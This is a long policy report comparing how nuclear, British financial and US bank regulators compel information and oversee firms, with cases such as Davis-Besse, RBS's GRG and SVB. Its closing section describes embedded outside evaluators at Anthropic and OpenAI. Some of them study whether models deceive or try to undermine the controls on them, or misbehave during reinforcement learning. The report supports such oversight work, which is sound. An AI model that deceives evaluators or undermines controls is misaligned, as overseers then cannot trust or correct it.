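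A FirstEnergy official told investigators he had shown one of the resident inspectors the photographs of the head in 2000. The inspector didn't remember them but had no reason to doubt the official's account. He said he would not have thought the rust was significant at the time, and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would deal with it before restarting. The other inspector said he might well have read the report containing the photographs, but that he too would have trusted the company's plan to clean the head.

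The inspectors had the access they needed. Someone had apparently shown one of them the best evidence, but he did not know what it meant. They were also short of time, because plants typically produce several hundred problem reports a month. Technical specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have recognised the danger, but the inspectors and their regional office did not pass on information they considered unimportant. The regional inspector who oversaw work on the head in 2000 did not know about the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid corrosion. An outside evaluator placed at an AI company could have the same trouble with test logs, even with permission to read them all.

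The NRC had also not fully followed up on an earlier corrosion problem at Davis-Besse. In 1999 it found that boric acid had corroded several bolts on a valve, and it cited FirstEnergy for a violation. The company agreed to improve its corrosion programme. NRC inspectors reviewed the completed improvements and the plans for the rest, but never checked whether the company carried out those plans.

### Penalties and prosecutions

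In 2005 the NRC proposed a $5.45 million civil penalty for the corrosion and related violations. In January 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, in which prosecutors hold back a criminal case while the company keeps to agreed terms. The subsidiary admitted that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to persuade it that the plant could safely run past the end of 2001.

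Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a consultant. In 2007 and 2008, juries convicted both employees and acquitted the consultant. Neither employee went to prison. These cases show that people who give false answers to a nuclear regulator can face personal consequences, but a manager deciding what to write in autumn 2001 could have expected years to pass before anyone faced a jury.

The two payments came to about $33 million, whereas the two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million in repairs, other work and replacement electricity. An honest operator with the same hole in its reactor would have had to pay for most of the same repairs and electricity, so the larger sum should not be treated as a punishment for lying. An operator that hides a defect may hope to repair it quietly at the next planned shutdown, and the threatened fine would have to be large enough to outweigh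 that hope.

### The investigations and the NRC's defence

An NRC task force reported in September 2002 that the agency, FirstEnergy and the nuclear industry had failed to follow up adequately on experience at other reactors. It also found that FirstEnergy's answers to the bulletin were inconsistent with information the task force had identified. It wrote that the NRC might have found the leaks and corrosion "a few months sooner" if it had had that information in the autumn of 2001.

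The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, was harsher, concluding in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor* (Meserve, 2003), the chairman's reply on behalf of all the commissioners, accepted one of the Inspector General's five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO could find nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim about cost, because the NRC had not documented several important meetings, including the one at which it decided to allow the delay.

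In a second report, in October 2003, the Inspector General blamed poor communication within the NRC for its failure to act on the leaks. The agency was more receptive to this report than to the first. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004), a senior official, agreed that the agency's programmes needed improvement.

GAO concluded that the NRC should have discovered the corrosion and that its process for allowing the delay lacked credibility. The NRC agreed with many of GAO's findings but complained that the draft report left out how heavily it must rely on operators for complete and accurate information. GAO added a description of operators' duty to provide such information, but maintained that the NRC should not rely on it unduly. GAO's argument is stronger, because by the task force's own estimate, accurate answers in 2001 would have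 exposed the corrosion only a few months earlier, and the NRC's inspectors had seen the symptoms for years before that.

The NRC also rejected two of GAO's five recommendations. It said it already had enough guidance on when to shut down a plant. It refused to develop a way to assess each operator's commitment to safety, arguing that such judgments were subjective and that direct involvement would amount to managing the plant. GAO answered that the NRC could look for changes in an operator's approach to safety without telling the operator how to run the plant.

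The NRC made substantial changes. It required operators to examine their reactor heads more extensively, which was probably the most valuable change because it made them look at the metal. It also trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and cracking, and revised its guidance on how inspectors follow up problems and how operators carry out their commitments. Its senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, but the agency had completed fewer than half of them by March 2004.

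The NRC also required FirstEnergy to obtain its approval before restarting Davis-Besse. This reversed the situation in 2001 and put the company in much the same position as a British operator at a hold point. FirstEnergy replaced the damaged head and the plant's management and, at the request of an NRC panel, reviewed its own safety culture. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, on condition that the company commission an independent assessment of its safety culture every year for five years.

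### Inspection after the 2025 reforms

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The order also required the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens in its Reactor Oversight Process, which it uses to inspect and rate plants. During the government shutdown that autumn, the NRC listed work under the order among the critical activities that would continue.

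An executive order cannot repeal the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC keeps the subpoena power the Act gives it. In February 2026, NRC regulations still guaranteed resident inspectors immediate access to their plants. The NRC can more easily change how many hours inspectors spend on a plant and what they examine there.

The NRC made changes of that kind in 2000, when it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process. It dropped its inspections of operators' corrosion programmes, which it had rarely carried out because other work took priority. It also limited inspection reports to matters of more than minor significance, so they stopped mentioning the leakage at Davis-Besse, which was below the permitted limit. The plant then received only green ratings, the best available, until workers found the cavity.

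## British financial regulators: document demands, interviews and skilled-person reviews

Two regulators supervise finance in Britain. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks, insurers and the largest investment firms are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Most financial businesses need authorisation to operate. Both regulators get their information powers from Part XI of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which provides for written demands, reviews by outside experts, formal investigations with compelled interviews, and police searches. A regulator can use these powers in any order, provided it meets the conditions for each one it uses.

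### Production notices

Section 165, the first of the Act's *Powers to gather information* (2021), lets the regulator demand information and documents from a firm by written notice. An officer with written authorisation can also require the firm to hand over the same material without delay, which leaves it less time to change its records. The regulator can choose the form in which the firm provides information, and can require it to verify that information or authenticate a document.

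Regulators can also send a production notice to whoever controls an authorised firm, and to the service providers of insurers and certain investment firms. This power does not cover ordinary suppliers to banks, but the PRA can separately demand information under section 165A from anyone who provides a service to an authorised firm. It can do so only if it considers that the service, or a failure to provide it, would be likely to seriously threaten the stability of the British financial system. A company whose AI model many banks relied on could in principle receive such a notice, though the PRA could ask only for information that might bear on financial stability.

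Section 165A has more safeguards than section 165. The PRA must warn the recipient, give its reasons and allow time for a reply before imposing a demand, unless it needs the information immediately. Before it could use the power, it also had to publish a policy on its use, approved by the Treasury. These safeguards make sense because the recipient may never have applied for a financial licence or accepted the supervision that comes with one.

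Either regulator can also use section 165 on behalf of a foreign regulator that asks for help. The British regulator may consider whether the other country would help Britain in return, and may ask the foreign regulator to contribute to the cost. A foreign regulator can therefore obtain evidence held in London that it has no power to demand directly.

### When a regulator orders an outside review

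A production notice is of limited use if the firm's records are poor. Under section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the regulator can instead obtain a report from a skilled person, an outside expert with the relevant skills. The report can cover any matter about which the regulator has demanded or could demand information, so the threshold is as low as for a production notice.

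The PRA uses these reviews to identify or monitor risks, prevent them from growing, or deal with their consequences. Suppose a bank has submitted several inaccurate returns and says it has fixed the problem. The PRA could demand the bank's own account of the fix, but if it doubts that the bank can or will assess itself objectively, it can have an accountant test the reporting system instead. It also considers whether its own staff have the time and expertise to do the work. The PRA rarely orders a review to support enforcement, for which it has investigators, but it may rely on a review's findings if enforcement follows.

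In most cases the firm proposes candidates for the skilled person, the regulator approves one, and the firm signs the contract. The PRA directs firms to a panel of suppliers and asks for a shortlist, whereas the FCA lets them nominate any suitable supplier, according to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*. Otherwise, the regulator chooses the skilled person and signs the contract itself, usually after inviting bids where appropriate. The firm normally pays in both cases. The FCA always sets the scope of its reviews, so a firm cannot exclude an awkward subject by choosing the skilled person.

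Section 166A applies when a regulator considers that a firm has broken a rule requiring it to collect information and keep it up to date. A skilled person then collects or updates that information. This is useful when a production notice would fail because the firm never kept the records, but only if the regulator had already made a rule requiring them.

### The reviewer's contract and the duty to help

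A consultant normally owes confidentiality to its client. The PRA's *Use of skilled persons* (2014) changes that by prescribing terms that a firm must include in its contract with a skilled person. Chapter 5 of the FCA's Supervision manual covers the scope of a review, the appointment of the skilled person and the firm's duties.

Under the PRA's terms, the skilled person must cooperate with the PRA and tell it about any suspected breach that may be significant to the PRA's decisions. They must also tell the PRA if they believe the firm may fail to meet the basic conditions of its authorisation or may go out of business. The firm waives any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. If the PRA asks, the skilled person must hand over interim reports, source data, working papers and any drafts the firm has seen.

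The firm must send the PRA a draft of the contract before signing it. The contract must give the PRA the right to enforce these terms directly, and the firm and the reviewer cannot change them without the PRA's consent. The reviewer cannot use an unrelated dispute, such as an unpaid bill, to resist enforcement, and an arbitration clause does not bind the PRA. A bank that dislikes the early findings therefore cannot end the PRA's access to them by settling privately with the reviewer.

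The firm must give the skilled person all the help they reasonably require. The PRA expects this to include access to records during business hours, explanations, and permission to get information directly from the firm's auditor. Section 166 imposes the same duty on anyone who provides, or has ever provided, services to the firm related to the matter under review. If a bank's software supplier refused to explain how its system calculated a figure, the regulator could ask a court to order the supplier to help. Without this duty, a firm could outsource a task and the reviewer might have nobody to question about it.

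The duty to help is wider still under section 166A. According to *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* (2018), a skilled person collecting information can require help from anyone, whether or not they have worked for the firm. A confidentiality agreement does not prevent disclosure if the regulator approved the request in advance. Section 166 doesn't expressly override confidentiality agreements in this way, but a private contract could not simply cancel a supplier's legal duty to assist.

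### Who sees the drafts

The PRA expects the skilled person to send identical copies of each draft to the PRA and the firm at the same time. The firm can then comment in writing before the final version, which gives it a fair chance to correct mistakes. Because the PRA already has the earlier drafts, it can check whether the criticism became milder after the firm objected.

A skilled person appointed by the firm normally delivers the final report through the firm, while one appointed by the PRA delivers it directly to the PRA. In either case, the PRA may discuss the report with the skilled person alone. During the review, the skilled person usually tells the firm about conversations with the PRA, but may raise serious matters with the PRA first.

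### How many reviews, and at what cost

The FCA and PRA together commissioned 45 skilled-person reviews in 2025/26. Their predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, commissioned 18 in 2006/07, before the financial crisis, according to the consultancy Barnett Waddingham's *Skilled Persons Reviews*.

| | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews commissioned in 2025/26 | 31 | 14 |
| Of these, contracted directly by the regulator | 5 | 0 |
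| Reported cost | £47.6m for the 19 reviews completed that year | £7.0m (partly estimated) for the 14 commissioned that year |
| Average cost | £2.5m | £0.5m |
| Reviews in the latest quarter | 8 (April to June 2026) | 4 (March to May 2026) |

The two averages are not directly comparable because the FCA counts completed reviews and the PRA counts those it commissioned. Only six of the PRA's 14 reviews were complete when it reported.

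The number of reviews has fallen recently. The PRA commissioned half as many as in 2024/25, when it ordered 28 at a cost of £22.2m. It says that numbers vary from year to year, and that reviews of firms' regulatory reporting cost less on average than before. The FCA commissioned six reviews between July and September 2025, down from 14 in the same quarter of 2024 (Wiles, 2025, *FCA publishes skilled persons data for Q2 2025*). It ordered eight in the spring of 2026, one more than a year earlier, so the decline at the FCA may have stopped. In the PRA's latest quarter, one of the four reviews was under a direct contract (PRA, *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27*).

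Costs vary widely. Three of the FCA's completed reviews concerned insurance businesses and cost about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The other 16 must have averaged about £2.9m each. A bill of that size could deter a regulator from ordering a review of a small firm, although the PRA considers both the cost and whether the firm should have done the work anyway.

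The FCA ordered 27 of its 31 reviews at firms it supervises in groups, and only three at firms large enough to have a dedicated supervision team. Supervisors who deal with many firms at once presumably know less about each and have more use for outside help. Financial crime was the most common subject, with 12 reviews. Only one of the FCA's reviews and two of the PRA's 14 concerned technology and information management, so British regulators have fairly little recent experience using these reviews to examine complex software.

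### The review of RBS's Global Restructuring Group

The best-known skilled-person review examined how Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) treated struggling business customers. The bank's Global Restructuring Group (GRG) managed loans to companies in financial difficulty or that seemed to be heading for it. In November 2013 Lawrence Tomlinson, a businessman advising the government, published a report accusing the bank of pushing viable companies into distress for its own profit. Many owners had lost their businesses and blamed GRG.

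RBS hired the law firm Clifford Chance, which reported in April 2014 that it had found no evidence for the central accusation. The FCA had meanwhile ordered its own review under section 166, and in January 2014 it announced that the consultancy Promontory would carry it out with the accountants Mazars. They examined 207 customers' cases from 2008 to 2013, and Promontory delivered the final report in September 2016, more than two and a half years after the announcement.

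Promontory also rejected the most serious allegation, that RBS had deliberately engineered companies' transfer to GRG. But it found that GRG had treated customers inappropriately in many cases, and that some of this treatment was systematic. The two reports differed in large part because the reviewers asked different questions. A company that commissions its own inquiry can limit it to the most serious allegation and truthfully announce that the inquiry rejected it. The FCA had asked about the treatment of customers more generally, so Promontory's review had to cover more than whether RBS had engineered the transfers.

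In November 2016 the FCA published a short summary of the findings. On the same day RBS announced a complaints scheme and automatic refunds of certain fees, for which it set aside £400m. Customers wanted to read the full report, partly because it might help them claim compensation, but the FCA declined to publish it.

The obstacle was section 348 of the Act, which bars both regulators from disclosing confidential information about a person's business or affairs that they received in their work, unless the supplier of the information and, if different, the person it concerns consent. This confidentiality duty also applies to a skilled person, including for information that comes directly from the firm. Breaching it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The duty also overrides freedom of information requests, so it protects companies more than the equivalent rule for British workplace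 inspectors does.

Information is not confidential if it is already lawfully public, or if it is summarised so that nobody could identify the person concerned. Treasury regulations also permit disclosure for certain purposes, such as helping the regulator do its job or passing information to other authorities. None of these exceptions gave customers a right to the report, which concerned a named bank and drew on that bank's files. The FCA maintained that it could not publish the full text without consent.

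The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the FCA, pressed for more. The FCA published a much longer summary in the autumn of 2017, and the committee had a barrister, Andrew Green QC, compare it with the full report to check that it was fair. This was a sensible compromise, since an independent reader could assure the public that the FCA had not hidden the worst findings, but it did not satisfy the customers or the committee. In February 2018 the committee required the FCA to hand over the full report and published it under parliamentary privilege, which protects Parliament's proceedings from legal challenge.

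Section 348 therefore kept the full report from the public for about 17 months after Promontory finished it, until Parliament used its own powers to release it. A regulator that promises confidentiality can expect firms to be more forthcoming, but people harmed by a firm may have to rely on the regulator's account of what happened. The same conflict would arise if a skilled person examined an AI developer's safety tests, because the most informative parts of the report would probably be those the developer considered confidential.

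The review also covered activity that the FCA could not punish. Most commercial lending of the kind GRG managed was unregulated, and in 2018 the FCA announced that it could not discipline the bank's senior managers over that lending. A section 166 review could still cover it, because RBS was an authorised firm and the FCA could demand information about its business.

### Whether a firm's own reviewer can be independent

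A reviewer who hopes for more work from a bank has a reason to be lenient with it. In 2025/26 the firm under review signed the contract with the reviewer in 26 of the FCA's 31 cases. Only 11 suppliers carried out the 31 reviews between them, and they may also sell advice to financial firms. The regulator has some influence too, because a supplier that produces weak reports may struggle to win approval for later reviews.

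The regulators address this problem partly through the rules on contracts and drafts. The PRA also considers any conflicts of interest before approving a candidate. For example, a consultant that designed a bank's computer system may be unsuitable to judge whether it works, and an auditor that approved a set of accounts may be reluctant to find fault with them. If none of the firm's proposed candidates seems independent enough, the regulator can appoint a reviewer itself.

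These safeguards depend on how actively the regulator uses them. The PRA says that in most cases it will not need to see source data or working papers, so it will often have to rely on the reviewer's selection of evidence. Direct appointment makes it harder for a firm to choose a sympathetic reviewer, but the PRA did not use it in 2025/26. Even a directly appointed reviewer can seek other work from the firm later, unless the contract forbids it.

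There is little evidence on whether the safeguards work. The regulators publish the number and cost of reviews, but their annual figures don't show how often they reject a firm's candidate or find a report too lenient. According to Barnett Waddingham, the PRA was much happier with the quality of reports by about 2014 than before, but a regulator may be satisfied with a report because it doesn't know what the reviewer left out. The GRG review is better evidence, because it shows that a reviewer can severely criticise the bank that pays for the work.

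In August 2015, while the GRG review was under way, New York's Department of Financial Services accused Promontory of softening reports about Standard Chartered's compliance with sanctions, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers. Promontory at first rejected the accusation, then agreed to pay $15m and accepted that its work had not met the department's current requirements. The case shows why a regulator would want every draft as well as the final report. It doesn't show that section 166 fails, because Standard Chartered had hired Promontory itself, outside the British regime.

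A regulator ordering a similar review of an AI developer could have more trouble finding a suitable expert. Relatively few organisations can test the most capable models, and some of them already work with the developers or depend on them for access. A strict rule against conflicts of interest might exclude most of the people who understand the evidence.

### Investigators and compelled interviews

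A regulator that wants to question people formally can appoint investigators, who may be its own employees. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives them wider powers as the suspected wrongdoing becomes more specific or harder to trace:

| Type of investigation | What justifies it | Who must answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| General (section 167) | Good reason to examine a firm's business, ownership or control | The firm and people connected with it, such as its employees |
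| Particular breaches (section 168(1) and (4)) | Signs that, for example, someone broke the regulator's rules or is unfit for their job | The same people, and anyone else if the investigator considers it necessary or expedient |
| Market abuse and unauthorised business (section 168(2)) | Signs of, for example, insider dealing or unlicensed financial business | Anyone who may have relevant information |

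In all three types of investigation, investigators can demand relevant documents from any person. The differences matter most for outsiders who have relevant information but wrote nothing down. In a general investigation of a bank, a business customer with no other connection to the bank would have to hand over relevant letters but could decline an interview. In an insider-dealing investigation, the same customer would also have to answer questions and give any other help it reasonably could.

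The regulator normally gives the person under investigation written notice and reasons. It need not do so in market abuse cases, or in a case about a particular breach if it believes notice would frustrate the investigation. Insider dealers, for example, might delete evidence from their phones if they were given notice.

The FCA's standard practice is to use its statutory powers to compel information, even when people seem willing to talk. It says this is fairer, more transparent and more efficient. Compulsion can also help witnesses, since an employee who has to answer can more easily explain the disclosure to an employer than one who volunteered. With criminal suspects, the FCA may prefer voluntary interviews under caution, because prosecutors generally can't use a compelled answer against the person who gave it. It also usually asks victims of fraud and other outsiders to cooperate voluntarily.

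A witness may bring a lawyer, but the FCA may refuse a particular lawyer who could prejudice the investigation. The FCA's example is a lawyer who owes a duty of disclosure to the witness's employer. This protects junior staff, who might otherwise have to describe a manager's mistakes in front of someone obliged to report back to the company.

In a complex investigation, the FCA may send a demand in draft, usually allowing no more than three business days for comments on whether the deadline is practical. Once it has issued the final demand, it will not normally extend the deadline without compelling reasons. A firm that needs longer to search its systems therefore has to say so at the beginning, when it may not yet know how much material it has.

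### Search warrants

Section 176, reproduced in *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, lets a magistrate issue a search warrant after someone has failed to comply with a demand. A magistrate can also issue one before any demand, if the recipient would probably refuse it or destroy the material. This second kind of warrant can cover the premises of authorised firms and certain related businesses, or anyone's premises if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a sufficiently serious offence has taken place or is under way.

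The police may use reasonable force. The warrant can authorise other people to accompany them, so a specialist who understands the records can help identify the right ones. The police can also require anyone on the premises to explain a document or say where it is. They may take steps to preserve material as well as remove it, which is useful when the evidence is on a computer system that would be difficult to seize.

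### Penalties for refusing, lying and destroying evidence

The FCA and PRA enforce demands under Part XI by certifying a failure to comply to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland. They can't fine someone for ignoring a demand unless that person has also broken one of their rules. Under section 177, the court can punish anyone who had no reasonable excuse as if they were in contempt. If a company fails to comply, the court can deal with its directors and other officers in the same way, which gives them a personal reason to make sure the company answers.

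Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives false or misleading information in response to a demand commits a crime and can be imprisoned for up to two years. The same maximum applies to anyone who destroys, hides or falsifies a relevant document when they know or suspect that an investigation is under way or likely. They have a defence if they can show they did not intend to conceal the facts in the document from the investigator. Obstructing a search under warrant carries up to three months in prison.

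The section 177 offence of destroying documents applies only when an investigation is under way or likely. A firm that routinely deletes its messages after 30 days, when no investigation is likely, would not commit it. Other rules may require the firm to keep those messages, but section 177 alone does not guarantee that they will still exist when a regulator asks for them.

The first prosecution for destroying documents showed how hard the offence can be to prove. The FCA was investigating Konstantin Vishnyak for suspected insider dealing and required him to hand over his phone. Juta CompliNews' *Man appears at court for destruction of documents offence in the UK* reports that the FCA alleged he then deleted WhatsApp from it. BCLP's *FCA fail to secure conviction in first criminal prosecution* records that he had apparently made about £3.78m by trading in the shares concerned. The FCA later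 dropped the insider-dealing investigation but charged him in September 2019 with destroying documents.

A jury acquitted him, which the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys called "something of a setback for the FCA". Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors doubted that he knew the messages were relevant or accepted that he had no intention of concealing them from the FCA. Both issues are difficult for a prosecutor when the messages no longer exist.

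The offence can still lead to prison. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, has an identical offence in its own legislation. It used that offence to convict a man named Kingston of destroying phones that held messages relevant to a bribery investigation, and he was sentenced to 12 months in prison, according to WilmerHale's *Aim for the crime, shoot for the cover-up*. One acquittal and one conviction are too few to show how likely a prosecution is to succeed, but anyone tempted to delete damaging messages would have to weigh a real risk of prison against what the messages might prove.

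### The duty to volunteer information

The FCA's Principle 11 also requires authorised firms to deal with their regulators openly and cooperatively, and to tell the FCA, even without a demand, anything about themselves that it would reasonably expect to know. The PRA has a similar rule. A firm that ignores a production notice may therefore face disciplinary action as well as contempt proceedings. The FCA will not discipline someone simply for declining a voluntary interview, though it may sometimes draw an adverse inference.

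The PRA relied on this duty in December 2021, when it fined Standard Chartered £46.55m. The PRA had been worried that the bank might run short of US dollars in a crisis, so it had asked the bank to report a specially designed measure of that risk. Between March 2018 and May 2019 the bank made five errors in reporting the measure, which left the PRA without a reliable picture of its dollar position. The bank took four months to tell the PRA about one of the errors, while it investigated internally. The PRA found that the bank had failed to be open and cooperative and that its controls over reporting were inadequate. The fine would have been £66.5m if the bank had not agreed to settle.

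The PRA could act against the bank for the delay itself, without proving to a jury that anyone intended to conceal anything, so this case was much easier to bring than the Vishnyak prosecution. A firm may reasonably want to understand an error before reporting it, but the regulator may meanwhile be making decisions based on the wrong figure. An AI developer with the same duty would have to tell its regulator promptly about any fault it found in a safety test it had already reported, even before it knew how much the fault had changed the result.

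## US bank examiners and the evaluators placed inside AI companies

American bank regulators seldom need to send a production notice, because their examiners routinely read a bank's records on its premises. Unlike an investigation, which begins when a regulator suspects a breach, an examination takes place on a schedule. Examination is effectively continuous at the largest banks, where teams of examiners work on site all year, much like resident inspectors at a nuclear plant.

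Three federal agencies examine US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, the Federal Reserve examines the state-chartered banks that are its members, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines most of the others.

### What examiners can demand

Under section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, an OCC examiner can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations* reproduces the section, and the U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* had the same wording in July 2026. This power is broad enough that examiners don't have to identify a document in advance. They can read a batch of loan files, notice something odd in one and ask for whatever would explain it.

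Examiners can also examine a bank's affiliates, such as a sister company, as far as necessary to understand how the two affect each other. If the affiliate refuses, the bank itself faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and could lose its right to operate. A banking group therefore gains little by moving records to an affiliate to keep them from examiners.

Section 1820(d), in the U.S. Code's *Administration of Corporation* (2021), requires a full-scope, on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months. The interval is 18 months for a bank with assets under $3 billion, provided it is well capitalised and well managed, faces no formal enforcement case and has not recently changed hands. A more recent summary of the code by PolicyRisk still gives the 12-month rule. The schedule binds the regulator as well as the bank, so an agency must examine the bank even if it would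 rather avoid a confrontation.

If someone won't cooperate, the agency can subpoena testimony and documents and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas. This power comes from section 1818(n), part of the U.S. Code's *Termination of status as insured depository* (2002). Wilfully disobeying a subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Corruptly obstructing an examination is punishable by up to five years under section 1517 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. The obstruction offence covers routine examinations, unlike the British offence of destroying documents.

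Banks pay for OCC examinations through fees that the OCC sets, but unlike a British firm that proposes its own skilled person, they have no say in who examines them. To discourage examiners from going easy on a possible future employer, federal law also bars senior examiners from accepting paid work from a bank for a year after leaving if they oversaw that bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job.

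### Two rules that make candour cheaper

A bank's most revealing document about a problem may be its lawyers' advice on it. In most American courts, a company that shows a privileged document to one outsider can no longer withhold it from others. Without an exception to this rule, a bank that gave its lawyers' advice to an examiner might have to give it to customers who later sued. Congress created an exception in 2006. Under section 1828(x) of Title 12, a bank that submits privileged information to a banking regulator during supervision keeps its privilege against everyone else.

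Section 1828(x) does not settle whether the bank has to hand over the memo. Regulators have long argued that their examination powers let them demand privileged documents, and many bank lawyers disagree. But a bank has much less reason to withhold a memo if giving it to regulators doesn't let its opponents in court obtain it. The section doesn't cover private evaluators, so an AI developer that showed one of them legal advice about a failed safety test would risk having to disclose that advice in a later lawsuit.

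The other rule protects confidential supervisory information, which includes examination reports, the ratings examiners give a bank and their letters about its faults. The agencies treat this information as their own property, and a bank generally may not publish it without permission. An exemption in the Freedom of Information Act also lets the agencies withhold it from the public. The main reason for the secrecy is that a published poor rating might start a bank run and bring down a bank that could have recovered. Bankers may also speak more openly if they know their answers will stay private.

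Critics object that this secrecy also hides supervisory failure. If examiners find a serious weakness but let the bank take years to fix it, depositors and investors usually can't tell. Congress allowed one exception in section 481. If a national bank has not satisfied the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may publish the examination report after giving the bank 90 days' notice.

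### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day.

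The Federal Reserve had been SVB's main federal supervisor. In April 2023 it published a review of its own work, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, and released many of the examiners' letters to the bank. The letters showed that examiners had known about many of the bank's problems. In late 2021 they issued six findings on how SVB managed the risk of running out of cash, criticising its stress tests and its plans for raising emergency funds. In May 2022 they issued three more, on weak board oversight, poor risk management and ineffective internal audit. They lowered the bank's management rating that summer, and in November they criticised how it modelled interest-rate risk. When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

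The review put most of the blame on SVB's directors and managers, but it also criticised the examiners for failing to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. In 2021 the examiners rated SVB's liquidity satisfactory, despite having found basic faults in how the bank managed it. They began preparing an informal enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 but had not issued it when SVB failed.

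The review gave several reasons for the delay. As SVB grew, the Federal Reserve moved it to a team that supervised larger banks, and the handover slowed the work. The Federal Reserve had also relaxed its rules for banks of SVB's size after Congress changed the law in 2018. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr had taken office only in July 2022, so he was largely blaming the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the explanation. The review is more reliable about what examiners wrote and when they wrote it than about why they hesitated.

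Examiners had also underestimated SVB's most important danger, interest-rate risk. The bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but examiners did not issue a finding on it until November 2022. They still understood much more of their evidence than the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who saw the evidence there without understanding it. A stronger power to demand information would have made little difference to either group.

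It is harder to say whether secrecy made things worse. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so many customers had good reason to want to know about the examiners' findings. Publishing them in 2022 might have forced the managers to act, or it might have started the run a few months earlier. The Comptroller's power to publish did not apply to SVB, which was not a national bank.

### Bank supervision since 2025

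Regulators have since narrowed what examiners focus on. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to limit most formal criticism to problems that could materially harm a bank's finances. The OCC also dropped its own fixed examination requirements for smaller banks from January 2026, although the timetable in section 1820(d) still applies. At the Federal Reserve, Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, told examiners in a memo published in November 2025 to put material financial risks ahead of procedures and paperwork. She also planned to cut the Fed's headquarters supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

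SVB partly supports both sides of this argument. Examiners spent a lot of effort on its governance and planning while the losses on its bonds grew, which is roughly Bowman's complaint about the old approach. But the weaknesses in governance were an early warning, and examiners could find it harder to raise such weaknesses in time if they must first show likely financial harm. An AI regulator would face a similar choice, since poor record-keeping at a developer might be mere untidiness or the first sign that its safety tests are unreliable.

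### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The idea of copying bank supervision came from the AI industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that each leading AI company admit a team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's, citing embedded bank supervisors as a precedent. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

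Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material but can't veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

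Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar pledge in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as assessors. Their tasks are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

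Transluce published unusually detailed terms for its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' step-by-step reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get any further access. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

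| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Federal law | Anthropic's permission | Agreements with OpenAI |
| Scope | All the bank's affairs, and its affiliates' where relevant | Employee-like access | Agreed subjects and materials |
| Redaction | The bank can't edit the examiner's report | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
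| Publication | Normally secret | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not report results on unreleased models |
| Who can end it | Congress, by changing the law | Anthropic, since no law requires it to continue | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months; OpenAI must agree to any extension |
| Penalty for withholding | Fines or prison, and in some cases loss of the bank's charter | No statutory penalty | No statutory penalty, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused |

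### What the differences mean in practice

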